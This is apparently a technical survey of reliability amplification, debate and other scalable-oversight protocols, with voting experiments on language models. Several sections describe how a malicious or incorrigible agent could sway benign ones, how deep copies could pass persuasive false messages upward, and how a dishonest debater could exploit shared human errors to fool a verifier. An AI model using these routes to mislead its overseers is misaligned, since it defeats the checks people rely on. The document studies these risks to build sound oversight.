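Choosing among the three proposals at random does not reduce the error rate. As the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explains in the *Alignment Newsletter*, there is a chance of about 3ε that exactly one agent is bad, and a one-third chance of then picking its proposal, so the error rate is still about ε. To improve on that, the two benign agents must get one of their proposals chosen more than two-thirds of the time. If *q* is 10%, the scheme reduces an error rate of 1% to 0.32%. If *q* is zero, the error rate falls to 0.03%, the same as for a majority vote among three gates.

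### HCH and the cost of a delegation tree

In capability amplification, agents that receive sub-questions can also delegate. The limit of this process closely resembles what Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH." A person, Hugh, has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on forever. According to *Capability amplification*, the limit is uncomputable, and the computation needed to approach it grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

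A finite version stops at a fixed depth. Suppose a person divides a question into three parts and gives each to a copy of themselves, and the copies do the same, for five rounds in all. The tree then contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 calls. If each call fails with probability ε = 1% and a single bad call spoils the answer, the answer is sound with probability 0.99^364, or 2.6%.

| Arrangement | Calls | Chance of a sound answer |
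|---|---|---|
| No redundancy | 364 | 2.6% |
| Three votes at each node | 1,092 | 90% |
| Five votes at each node | 1,820 | 99.6% |
| Seven votes at each node | 2,548 | 99.99% |
| Every subtree triplicated | 199,290 | 99.96% |

In the rows with votes at each node, the copies working on a question agree on how to divide it. They send each sub-question down once and vote on the answer before passing it up. If three copies instead choose different sub-questions, each copy needs answers to its own three. Each question then leads to nine others instead of three, and the total is 3 × (1 + 9 + 81 + … + 9^5) = 199,290 calls, about 180 times as many as when the copies agree. The number of calls grows this quickly for the same reason as in von Neumann's 3^μ construction.

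These figures assume that calls fail independently, that each question has one right answer, and that a program counts the votes without error. If the count failed 1% of the time, a tree with three votes per node would be sound only 2.3% of the time, slightly less often than one with no voting.

### Good parts and a bad whole

The figures also assume that a tree without bad calls gives a good answer, which is controversial. Clerks who each handle a few symbols of a huge calculation can carry out instructions that none of them understands, and then their good intentions don't affect what the calculation does.

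*Capability amplification* includes a hard case of this kind. Copies of a person who has never encountered calculus have to write a very good textbook on general relativity, each working for only one day. Perhaps no copy can understand the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread across many copies. A vote at one node checks only that node's small part of the work.

Christiano hopes to combine benign parts in ways that add capability without introducing a search for harmful results, and he wanted to test by experiment whether people can divide difficult work this way. He doesn't claim that benign parts always make a benign whole.

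A tree can also spread some errors more readily than others. A copy deep in the tree might ignore its question and return an urgent, persuasive message. The copies above may pass it on because it is persuasive, even if it is false. A large tree could produce many such messages, and the most persuasive would be the most likely to reach the top. A badly worded question at the top causes a different problem, because every copy below works from it. Letting copies ask what the question meant would help only if they notice that it is unclear.

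### Many right answers

A logic gate has one correct output for each input, so working copies give the same output. But a request for a plan or an essay can have many good answers. Christiano gives the example of an agent that picks at random from 100 answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad. In 10,000 runs, each answer appears about 100 times, so counting identical answers doesn't show which one is bad. If the copies with good answers have no other way to settle on the same answer, the error rate can't fall below 1%.

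Approval voting may help because an agent can recognise a good answer that it wouldn't have given itself. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) describes how, in 2010, Everaere and colleagues extended Condorcet's jury theorem on majority votes in large groups to approval voting. Their version assumes that voters are more likely to approve the correct option than any incorrect one.

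This condition isn't enough for a group of three that includes an adversary. Suppose that the bad agent approves only its own proposal. Each benign agent approves its own proposal, the other benign proposal with probability *g*, and the bad one with probability *b*, all independently. If both benign agents approve the bad proposal, it always wins. If one does, it may win outright or tie with one or both of the others. If neither does, it can win only when all three proposals have one approval each. Breaking ties at random gives

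*q* = *b*² + 2*b*(1 − *b*)[(1 − *g*)² + *g*(1 − *g*) + *g*²/3] + (1 − *b*)²(1 − *g*)²/3.

With *g* = 90% and *b* = 10%, *q* is 7.9%, and the scheme reduces an error rate of 1% to 0.26%. If the benign agents can't tell good proposals from bad and approve half of each, *q* is 56% and the error rate rises to 1.7%. That is worse than choosing a proposal at random, because the bad agent receives approvals but never gives any to the others. Even if the benign agents always approve each other's proposals, voting beats a random choice only if *b* is below about 41%.

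With an error rate of 0.26% per node, the delegation tree gives a sound answer 38% of the time, compared with 90% for a perfect three-way vote. Christiano suggests repeating the procedure. If three groups of three then vote, and groups recognise bad proposals as well as single agents do, the error rate per node falls to 0.064%. The answer is then sound 79% of the time, and the tree takes 3,276 calls, not counting the discussions.

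### A plan that only one agent knows

Voting on each decision separately can fail when the decisions belong to one plan. Suppose three architects each design a different house and then vote on whose foundations to build. Only the winner knows how the rest of the house should fit those foundations, so the vote in effect hands the whole project to that architect. If the winner later makes a bad decision, the other two may not know enough to correct it or to finish the design.

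Christiano therefore requires that whenever one agent could form a private plan, the group can develop a shared plan that does the same job. If one agent fails, any of the others can then continue. A weaker condition would also work, where only pairs of agents can share a plan, but the third can judge between them if one later fails.

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle avoids this difficulty because the positions of the disks are all an agent needs to know to choose the next move. Many projects have no such complete record. Writing the plan down may help, but an agent's reasons for a choice can be hard to put into words, and developing a common plan takes time.

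### Agents of unequal ability

Unlike gates, agents can persuade each other, so a capable adversary might get the others to accept its output in a discussion. Christiano considers an agent that is a friendly human with probability 1 − ε and a malicious superintelligence with probability ε. In a discussion between two humans and a superintelligence, the superintelligence would probably have far more influence, even when it is wrong. He thinks any scheme of this kind probably needs agents of roughly equal ability.

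If a single bad agent can always persuade the others, adding agents is harmful because it raises the chance that at least one is bad. At ε = 1%, that chance is 1% for one agent and 2.97% for three. Three-way voting then reduces the delegation tree's chance of a sound answer from 2.6% to 0.002%.

A bad agent can do harm even if its own proposal never wins. Sometimes one of the two benign agents will propose an action with a hidden flaw, and the bad agent can tip the vote towards it. The benign agents can counteract this by favouring the better action if the bad agent is no more capable than they are. But a much more capable agent may see flaws that they can't, and they have no way to reduce that risk.

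### Time lost to arguing

Triplicating a gate takes three times the hardware, but each copy works as well as the original. Agents with a deadline have less time for their own answers because they also have to discuss, criticise and vote. If an eight-hour task includes two hours of discussion, each agent has six hours left for the problem. Christiano was unsure whether a scheme could make up for this loss. He therefore expected reliability amplification to reduce capability, while capability amplification reduces reliability.

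### Alternating the two amplifications

Christiano hoped to alternate the two amplifications and end up with an agent that is better in both respects. Training a fast agent to imitate the slow group after each round would keep the amount of computation from growing exponentially.

Suppose that a round of capability amplification raises capability by Δ′ and multiplies the error by *R*′, while a round of reliability amplification lowers capability by Δ and divides the error by *R*. After *m* rounds of the former and *n* rounds of the latter, capability has risen if

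*m*Δ′ > *n*Δ,

and the error has fallen if

*n* log *R* > *m* log *R*′.

Both hold if *m*/*n* lies between Δ/Δ′ and log *R*/log *R*′. Such a ratio exists exactly when Δ/Δ′ is smaller than log *R*/log *R*′, which rearranges to Christiano's condition:

Δ′/log *R*′ > Δ/log *R*.

The capability gained per unit of reliability lost must exceed the capability lost per unit of reliability gained, with reliability measured on a logarithmic scale.

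Suppose capability amplification multiplies the error by ten and a vote divides it by four, roughly as in the approval example. The condition requires Δ to be less than 60% of Δ′. If Δ is 40% of Δ′, a designer can hold two votes after each round of capability amplification. Each cycle raises capability by 20% of Δ′ and divides the error by 1.6.

Christiano also required the amplification procedure to be efficient enough to use in training. He thought it quite plausible that some procedure would meet the condition. The calculation assumes that the gains and losses stay the same from round to round, which nobody had shown.

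### Reducing ε to order ε²

If a vote reduces the error from ε to order ε², it meets the condition once ε is small enough, however much the vote reduces capability. For example, a vote that turns ε into 3ε² divides the error by *R* = 1/(3ε). As ε shrinks, *R* grows without limit, and so does log *R*.

Suppose that two rounds of capability amplification more than make up for the capability lost in one vote, and that each round multiplies the error by ten. An initial error rate of 1 in 100,000 rises to 1 in 1,000 after the two rounds, then falls to 3 in a million after the vote. The next cycle reduces it to about 3 in 10 million. But an initial rate of 1 in 10,000 rises to 3 in 10,000 after the first cycle, and later cycles raise it further. The dividing line in this example, 1 in 30,000, acts like the noise threshold of a circuit.

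An error of order ε² requires the two benign agents to reach the right consensus almost every time. The scheme's error is about 3ε*q* + 3ε², where *q* is the rate at which the benign agents lose to the bad one, so the first term dominates unless *q* is of order ε or smaller. If *q* is fixed, each vote only multiplies the error by about 3*q*, even when ε is tiny. Christiano thought this was the more likely case. Repeated voting can still make the error small, but each vote reduces capability, so success depends on the values of *R*, *R*′, Δ and Δ′. The reliability of the human and of the training method also sets a lower limit on the error.

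Some training methods need reliability amplification less than others. Suppose an agent learns to maximise a reward between 0 and 1, and its overseer fails 1% of the time. These failures change the expected reward of any action by at most 0.01, so the agent should still avoid actions that a working overseer would rate very low. An agent trained to imitate its overseer, however, would also learn to imitate the failures. Even with rewards, reliability amplification may still be necessary if training is imprecise and leaves some chance of a bad decision.

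### Shah's objection

Shah objected in a comment that the proposal seems to require the probability of failure to be small on every input. If the agents usually fail on a question, voting makes failure on it more likely. Christiano confirmed that a benign policy has to be benign for all inputs. His ε is the chance of drawing a bad policy, and does not cover an otherwise good policy that fails on a few inputs.

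Shah suggested that the scheme might make more sense for protecting an agent's corrigibility, its willingness to let people correct it. Corrigibility could be a property of the agent's motives, so it might not depend on the question. One incorrigible copy might also make the result of a whole delegation tree incorrigible, which would explain why capability amplification multiplies the risk.

But he was still unsure where such a failure would come from. If a particular input causes it, all three agents may fail together. If the inputs are so simple that the agent is always corrigible, there is no failure for a vote to correct. He also asked whether reliability amplification would be needed if methods for improving an agent's worst-case behaviour worked perfectly.

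Chance events in training are one possible source of failure. Training a model from different random starting points might usually produce a benign agent and occasionally a bad one. Drawing three agents would then mean training three models, because three calls to one model would share its fault. If the failure instead comes from random choices during each call, three calls to the same model could be enough.

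### Security amplification

Christiano treats inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, security amplification. He measures an agent's security by how hard bad inputs are to find, rather than by how many exist. Even if only one in a trillion random inputs is bad, the agent is still in danger if an attacker can easily find it. An agent trained to imitate people would probably inherit the inputs that make people behave badly, such as threats or misleading arguments.

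Christiano gives the example of an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire." If three copies read the phrase, all three fail, so voting doesn't help. His proposed remedy is meta-execution, in which no copy has to see the whole input. Separate copies might each look at one word and answer questions about it, while others use those answers to work out what the sentence means. The copies can also vary their wording at random, so that an attacker can't easily make one of them produce the phrase. The phrase may still appear by chance during a long computation, and reliability amplification could reduce that risk.

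*Universality and security amplification* develops the idea in terms of complexity. Suppose every input below some level of complexity is safe for a single agent. If a group can break more complex inputs into pieces below that level, the simplest successful attack on the group must be more complex than the simplest one on a single agent. Building groups out of groups could then make attacks too complex for anyone to carry out. The argument requires a suitable definition of complexity, a way to divide every input above some basic level into simpler pieces, and groups that behave corrigibly whenever all their members do.

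That last requirement is hard to guarantee, because agents who exchange small, harmless messages can together run any program, perhaps including one an attacker has hidden in the input. Christiano later added a note to his original proposal saying meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still considered the basic approach plausible.

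## Verifying a long computation with few human judgements

Delegation trees and repeated votes take many calls, which may be practical when a model answers them but not when people do. Suppose a model drafts a contract hundreds of pages long. People must judge whether each clause does what the parties want, and a misplaced comma can cost millions. But having experts read every draft a model produces in training would be too expensive.

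Theorists describe such a task as a computation of *s* steps, some of which put a yes-or-no question to a person. They model the person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. A strong model carries out the computation and predicts what people would say. The aim is to catch a wrong result using a number of real judgements that doesn't grow with *s*. Majority voting can't achieve this, because it needs several judgements for each question in the computation.

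Complexity theorists have long studied how a weak verifier can check the claims of a powerful but untrusted prover. Their best-known theorems hold for fully specified computations but not for those that query an arbitrary black box. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids this limitation by making two provers compete.

### Challenging one step

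In the simplest version, the oracle gives each question one fixed answer, which is correct by definition. One of the two models, A, writes out a transcript with the result of every step. The other model, B, then flags one step as wrong. The verifier checks that step, reading only the earlier results that the step uses and asking a person at most one question.

If A's final result is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from the ones before it, and B can find that step by running the computation. If every step is correct, no challenge can succeed. One human judgement therefore settles the dispute, however long the computation is. An honest model does little more work than the computation requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

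In another version, the models search for the error by halving. A gives the state of the computation at the midpoint, B predicts which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until one step remains. For a computation of a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds.

People give judgements only during training, when the models learn by playing against each other. After training, the system accepts A's output unless B objects. The method therefore depends on B finding errors and reporting them.

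### Judgements that vary

Two people can disagree about the same clause, and one person can answer differently on different days. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also considered a stochastic oracle, which answers yes to each question with some fixed probability, independently each time.

In this version, A states the probability *p̂* that the result is 1 at every step. Each model then supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. The fractional part of their sum is uniformly random as long as one model is honest, and the result is 1 if this fractional part is at most *p̂*. If B disputes a probability, the debate stops, and the verifier asks people that one question many times. A loses if the observed share of yes answers is too far from *p̂*.

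In one example, A reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and claims that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. If B objects, raters examine that study, and A wins if close to three quarters of them see a clear flaw.

How close depends on how sensitive the computation is. Let *K* be a number such that shifting every answer probability by at most η shifts the probability of the final output by less than *K*η. The verifier allows a discrepancy of 1/(600*K*) and takes

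*r* = 192(150*K*)² ln 100 ≈ 20 million × *K*²

judgements of the disputed question. This number doesn't depend on *s*, but even at *K* = 1 it is enormous. Measuring a share to within 10 percentage points takes only about 100 answers, but the number grows with the square of the precision, and here the tolerance is a sixth of a percentage point. A computer-checked version of the proof uses somewhat different constants.

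The precision is necessary because small errors can add up. Suppose a computation asks 1,000 questions and outputs 1 only if every answer is yes. If each answer is yes with probability 99.9%, the output is 1 about 37% of the time. If A claims 99.99% for every question, each claim is off by only 0.09 percentage points, but the output is 1 about 90% of the time. For this computation *K* is about 630 and *r* is about 8 trillion, so asking all 1,000 questions would take far less work. If the output is instead the majority of 1,000 answers that are each yes 80% of the time, *K* is only about 3. In general, the method reduces the growth in human work only if *K* is small compared with √*s*.

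The debate reaches the right verdict with probability at least 60%. Repeating it about 130 times and taking the majority verdict reduces the chance of error to 1%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if the oracle is wrong about some questions. They asked whether debate could tolerate errors on any set of questions of limited size, or arbitrary errors on a random set. They also assumed the models predict human judgement very accurately, and asked whether approximate predictions would be enough.

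### When nobody can find the flaw

Writing out every step in a form people can judge may take too much work. In recursive debate, A instead divides a claim into *q* subclaims, B picks one to dispute, and A divides that one further. After *d* rounds, a person judges the small claim that remains. The full tree has *q*^*d* such claims, but each debate follows only one branch.

This arrangement has a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. Suppose A claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test shows both models that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. B knows that one of the ten subclaims is false but can only guess which. After six rounds, B's chance of having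 followed the false branch is one in a million.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes B's task. B, now the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims instead of finding the false one. A, the prover, picks a subclaim and says whether B's estimate is too high or too low. A earns a reward if B's estimates in the next round, or a person's judgement in the final round, show that A was right.

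In the prime number example, B can give each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. A can't tell which range contains one, so it will usually pick a range where B's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If A hides the flaw again in the next round, the typical error falls to 1 percentage point, and A's reward also shrinks.

But giving B this freedom makes it harder for an honest A to win. Suppose A supports a true claim with 100 true subclaims, all of them necessary. B can say that the claim is false because exactly one subclaim is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. B therefore gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true, which is consistent with its answer about the claim and only one percentage point from the truth. A can pursue only one subclaim, so it gains almost nothing by exposing the error.

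The protocol therefore requires arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρη whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most η, even if the errors depend on each other. If the conclusion needs all *q* subclaims, the union bound gives ρ = *q*, and the example with 100 subclaims shows that no smaller value works.

A majority can be much more stable. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug support its use. At least a quarter of these supporting studies must be wrong to overturn the majority. If each is wrong with probability at most η, the expected share that are wrong is at most η, so the probability that this share reaches a quarter is at most 4η. The argument is therefore 4-stable, however many studies there are. To deny the conclusion outright, B would have to misstate the probability of at least one study by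 25 percentage points.

Errors can still grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so the protocol makes each round's reward ρ times larger than the last. This way, an honest A that exposes B in a late round gains more than it lost in earlier rounds.

Stability is needed only so that honest provers can succeed. A false argument loses on average whether or not it is stable, but a true one also loses on average if A can't find a stable way to divide it. Many mathematical proofs have this problem, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a formal proof checker for mathematical subclaims.

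The main theorem in the original 2025 version had an error because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. The corrected version uses each subclaim's overall probability. The result is still limited in practice because the bound on B's work contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for B exists. It constructs that strategy from the true answers, which nobody can compute in practice, so training would have to find the strategy another way.

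### Choosing subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) keeps the stability condition but doesn't ask B for probabilities. A divides a claim into subclaims and states which are true. B can either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case A loses, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round.

Suppose A says that two thirds of the papers on a question support its claim. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of those papers don't really support it, so B has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a false subclaim by picking one of them at random. If A instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false subclaim can change the result. B's chance of finding it may be only 1/50, but B can win by pointing this out.

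For other ways of combining subclaims, a linear program gives the best probabilities for B's choice. If the argument is ρ-stable, B then has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim whenever the conclusion is false. After *d* rounds the chance is at least ρ^(−*d*). With ρ = 4 and five rounds, this is one in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates give a 99% chance of catching a false claim. Each debate ends with one human judgement, so this takes about 4,700 judgements, while the full tree has 9.5 billion claims at the bottom if every claim has 99 subclaims.

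The prover-estimator guarantee holds on average over many questions, and B's winning strategy depends on A's. Li and colleagues guarantee that an honest B can expose each false claim with a strategy that works against any opponent. They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only as a black box. When the best way to divide a claim has sensitivity ρ at every step, finding a flaw takes on the order of ρ^*d* judgements. A protocol that needs fewer judgements would have to assume something about them, such as a known relation between the answers to similar questions.

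### Checking a single model

Debate needs one of the two models to argue honestly and to be about as capable as its opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the need for a second model, but only for certain computations. If the output depends on each of many unpredictable answers, a verifier with a single untrusted model has to check them all.

They therefore consider τ-robust computations, whose output stays the same when any set of the oracle's answers, up to a fraction τ of the total, is wrong. The model lists all the questions and answers and proves that the claimed output follows from them. The verifier then asks the oracle a random sample of the questions. If the output is wrong, more than a fraction τ of the listed answers must be wrong, so *t* random checks miss all of them with probability at most (1 − τ)^*t*. At τ = 10%, 44 checks reduce this probability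 to below 1%, however long the list is.

Chen and colleagues argue that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They add that if a few mistaken judgements could overturn a result, it wouldn't mean much anyway.

But adding redundancy to each question separately may not be enough. Suppose a computation needs 1,000 correct judgements, and five people make each one. Three wrong answers to the same question, only 0.06% of the 5,000 answers, can still spoil the output. Finding one of them by random sampling would take more work than checking the entire list. The redundancy has to protect the final result, as it does when the result summarises many separate pieces of evidence.

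The model also mustn't be able to change its list after learning which answers the verifier will check. Chen and colleagues fix the list in advance with a cryptographic hash of its contents. The number of oracle queries is of order 1/τ, but the guarantee covers only provers with limited computing power. Another version works even against provers with unlimited computing power, but the verifier's work grows with the length of the list.

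### Rewinding the model

Someone who runs the model can avoid this tradeoff by saving its state. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the verifier asks for one entry of the list, restores the model to its saved state and asks for another. The model has no memory of the earlier request, so each reply depends only on the entry requested, just as if the model had written down the list beforehand. The method needs no cryptography and works even if the model has unlimited computing power. It fails if the model can store notes somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind.

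The verifier must first process the description of the computation once. After that, its work for each input is nearly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/τ, while the prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits, with a small image classifier in place of a person. The classifier sees six pixels of a picture and names a digit, and it is right for 59.4% of random selections. Each computation asked it about many selections from one picture and reported whether a majority of its answers named a particular digit. The researchers used 50 pictures for which the majority was right and reasonably robust. They set the chance of accepting a wrong output at 2^−40, about one in a trillion:

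| | Smallest computation | Largest computation |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle answers in the computation | 256 | 67 million |
| Answers checked by the verifier (median) | 74 to 80 | 74 to 80 |
| Verifier's time | 0.45 ms | 1.9 ms |
| Time to run the computation directly | 0.00006 ms | 16 ms |

The number of checks stays the same because the median τ was between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size. The verifier became faster than direct computation at about seven million answers. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation at the largest sizes. Direct computation was unusually fast in this test because the classifier's answers were already in a table. If each answer came from a large model or a person, verification would save time on much smaller computations.

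A majority over random selections is also an easy case. At τ = 0.31, at least 81% of the answers agree with the result, so polling about 110 random selections would be just as conclusive without a prover. The protocol is more useful for robust computations whose output isn't a simple majority.

### Which wrong judgements remain

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) that the formal analyses of debate and single-prover protocols define correctness by human judgements. A protocol can therefore guarantee that its result follows from people's answers, but the result may still be false.

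Repeating a judgement can correct independent mistakes. The stochastic version of debate already allows for such mistakes, but the other protocols assume fixed answers, so they need a vote added. Suppose the person who checks answers in the rewinding protocol is wrong 5% of the time. The chance that 77 checks all confirm a correct list is then 2%. If several people judge each question until one answer leads by three votes, the chance rises to 99%, and the process takes about 260 judgements in total.

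Voting also works for the random-choice debate. If 0.1% of judgements are wrong, a true claim would survive all 4,700 debates only 1% of the time. Repeating each judgement until one answer leads by two votes raises this to more than 99% and roughly doubles the number of judgements.

These votes help against independent mistakes, but not against a mistake that most raters share. If 60% of qualified raters wrongly see a flaw in a study, A wins the stochastic debate by predicting 60%, even if A has correctly classified the study as sound.

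Robustness offers some protection against systematic errors. If people are consistently wrong on less than a fraction τ of the questions, the output is the same as if they had answered correctly. But people who share a false belief may be wrong on most questions about a topic. Similarly, in the digit experiment, if the classifier misread most selections from a picture in the same way, the protocol would confirm the wrong digit with the same one-in-a-trillion guarantee.

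A low average rate of systematic errors is less reassuring in recursive debate, because A chooses how to divide the claim. If A is dishonest and knows which false statements people tend to believe, it can build its argument from them. B may find a false subclaim, but the human judge will accept that subclaim as true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human input among the problems that future protocols should address.

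Zhang and colleagues instead account for the checker's mistakes. To check a claim, one person questions one model in rounds, rejecting the claim at the first failed check and accepting it after enough passes. The analysis requires limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. Both limits must hold whatever happened in earlier rounds, but the rounds needn't be independent.

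One example is Freivalds' test of a matrix product, which multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector of zeros and ones. A wrong product fails at least half the time. If the person checking makes a mistake in 5% of tests, they must require eight passes to keep the chance of accepting a wrong product below 1%. A correct product passes all eight 66% of the time. At a mistake rate of 1%, seven passes are enough, and a correct product passes all seven 93% of the time.

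The limits have to come from knowledge of the task and the person. Zhang and colleagues also discuss an organiser who checks a conference schedule for conflicts. If the organiser doesn't realise that two names belong to the same speaker, they will always approve a schedule that books this speaker twice at the same hour.

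## Experiments with people and language models

People used redundancy in long calculations well before there were machines to do them. In the 1760s the British Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, began publishing the *Nautical Almanac*, whose tables of the Moon's position helped sailors find their longitude. He paid people to calculate the tables at home. For much of the work, two of these human computers made the same calculations separately, and a third person, the comparer, looked for differences between their results. Mary Croarken recounts in *Tabulating the Heavens* (2003) that Maskelyne dismissed two computers who were caught copying from each other, because comparing copied figures would not reveal their errors.

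Honest human computers could also agree on a wrong figure. In an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engines, Dionysius Lardner observed that people who worked separately often made exactly the same mistake. He recommended having them use different methods. Engineers later took a similar approach with separately written programs.

### Dividing work among strangers

Two editors of the same paragraph will rarely produce the same text, so their work can't be compared digit by digit like that of two human computers. Bernstein and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Soylent* (2010), a word-processor add-in that sent passages to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They estimated that about 30% of the open-ended work they received was poor. Some workers corrected one obvious mistake and stopped, while others rewrote far more than they were asked to.

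The Find-Fix-Verify procedure splits an edit into three small jobs for different people. The first group marks places that need attention, and the program keeps those that several workers marked independently. A second group proposes corrections for each place. A third group votes on the proposals, which is possible because everyone in it judges the same short list.

In a proofreading test with 49 errors, the crowd found 33 and corrected 29 of those. Microsoft Word's grammar checker found only 15, but the crowd had missed seven of these, so together they found 40. Nine errors escaped both, slightly fewer than the 11 or so expected if their misses had been independent.

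The nonprofit Ought tested something closer to Christiano's delegation trees, in which nobody sees the whole problem. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues asked participants to judge claims about film reviews. The argument for each claim was a tree of smaller claims and quotations, and each participant saw only part of it. Participants could still tell some valid arguments from some invalid ones. Ought concluded that it needed better instructions and a better experimental design before it could say whether the approach was feasible, so Christiano's main empirical question, whether people can divide difficult thinking in this way, remained open.

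### A million steps without an error

Language models make experiments with far more steps practical. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues reported that their system MAKER had solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Each step was a fresh call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. The model received the rules, the previous move, the current position and a procedure for choosing the next move. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk in place. The model returned the move and the resulting position, which went into the next call.

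Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on random steps to choose a model and the number of votes. A model that reasoned at length could have had a lower error rate, but its higher price outweighed the saving from needing fewer votes. Among the commercial models, gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost.

They required the winning answer to lead by three votes. By the lead-by-*k* formula, this gives a million-step run at least a 95% chance of success if the error rate per call is below about 0.36% and errors are independent. At an error rate of 0.1%, roughly what they observed for short responses, the run would succeed 35% of the time with a required lead of two votes and 99.9% of the time with a lead of three.

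The first call for each step used a temperature of 0, so the model always chose its most probable next word. Later calls used 0.1, which adds a little randomness. Since every step needed at least three valid answers, the run took more than three million calls. Almost all of these calls were made in the first three rounds of voting, after which the number of undecided steps shrank exponentially.

One successful run is by itself weak evidence of how often such runs succeed, since it is compatible at 95% confidence with a success rate as low as 5%. The voting record is better evidence because it covers a million separate decisions. Even a simpler rule, which accepts the first answer to receive three votes, would have chosen the right move every time.

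### Discarding suspect responses

MAKER also discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) or in the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a model tends to write at length when its reasoning goes wrong. In one example, the model overlooked that a disk lay under another, found three legal moves instead of one, and kept disputing its own reasoning until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens.

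Each discarded response has to be replaced with another call, so if a fraction *v* of responses passes the filter, the number of calls grows by a factor of 1/*v*. Filtering lowers the error rate among the remaining responses. The error rate rose steeply, to around 10%, once responses passed about 700 tokens. But such long responses were so rare that removing them barely changed the average error rate, and the required lead would have been three even without the filter.

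The filter, which rejected long and misformatted responses, mattered more for shared errors. If every call fails independently with a probability of 0.1%, the first two votes should both be wrong on about one step in the whole puzzle. This happened much more often when long responses were allowed and a program repaired badly formatted answers instead of rejecting them. The filter removed some of the excess. Particular positions apparently caused the errors, so two calls on the same position were likely to go wrong together.

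The preliminary test had little chance of finding these shared errors. The model attempted 10,000 random steps twice and got no step wrong both times. At 95% confidence, that result still allows up to three shared errors per 10,000 steps, or about 300 in the full puzzle.

Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting and produced three different answers, two of them wrong. In both wrong answers, the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end and taken disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top one, so it moved disk 13 onto that peg. These two answers differed only in where they put disk 13 in the list that described the new position.

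This difference may have saved the run, because MAKER counted two answers as equal only if both the move and the new position matched, which split the wrong votes. If these three answers received all 18 votes, a lead of three means that the right answer got eight to ten and the wrong move got the other eight to ten. Counting by move alone would then have left the step undecided after 18 rounds.

A short program could have rejected both wrong answers, because each put a larger disk on a smaller one. MAKER's filter checked only the format and whether each disk appeared once. For a task with known rules, a quick check of those rules would guard against this shared error better than more votes.

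### What made the puzzle suitable

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle satisfies nearly every assumption behind the voting formulas. Each position has one correct next move, the number of steps is known in advance, and a program can compare answers exactly. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.

Every handover was also complete. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) works out how much this matters. If each handover preserves what is needed with probability e^(−*h*), a chain of *L* steps succeeds with probability at most

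e^(−(*L*−1)*h*),

however good the voting is. For a 95% chance of success over a million steps, *h* must be below about 5 in 100 million. A written summary would have to be astonishingly good to reach that, while passing the full position makes the loss almost zero by design.

A smaller experiment gave agents less of this help. They had to split a multiplication into simpler problems themselves, solve these and combine the results, with a vote at each stage. With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is evidence that voting also works for choosing how to divide a problem, though multiplication has exact answers and well-known methods.

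A few lines of code can solve the puzzle for any number of disks. It still works as a test of reliability, but because of this shortcut, the most useful evidence has to come from other tasks.

### Hard steps

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, two rows of *n* coloured pieces face each other on a line with one gap, and they change places by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, far fewer than the million in MAKER's run. As in the Towers of Hanoi, the model received the best strategy and made each move in a fresh call. The table gives the success rates of o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI:

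| Pieces per side | Moves | One call per move | Lead of three votes | Voting with lookahead (LEAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

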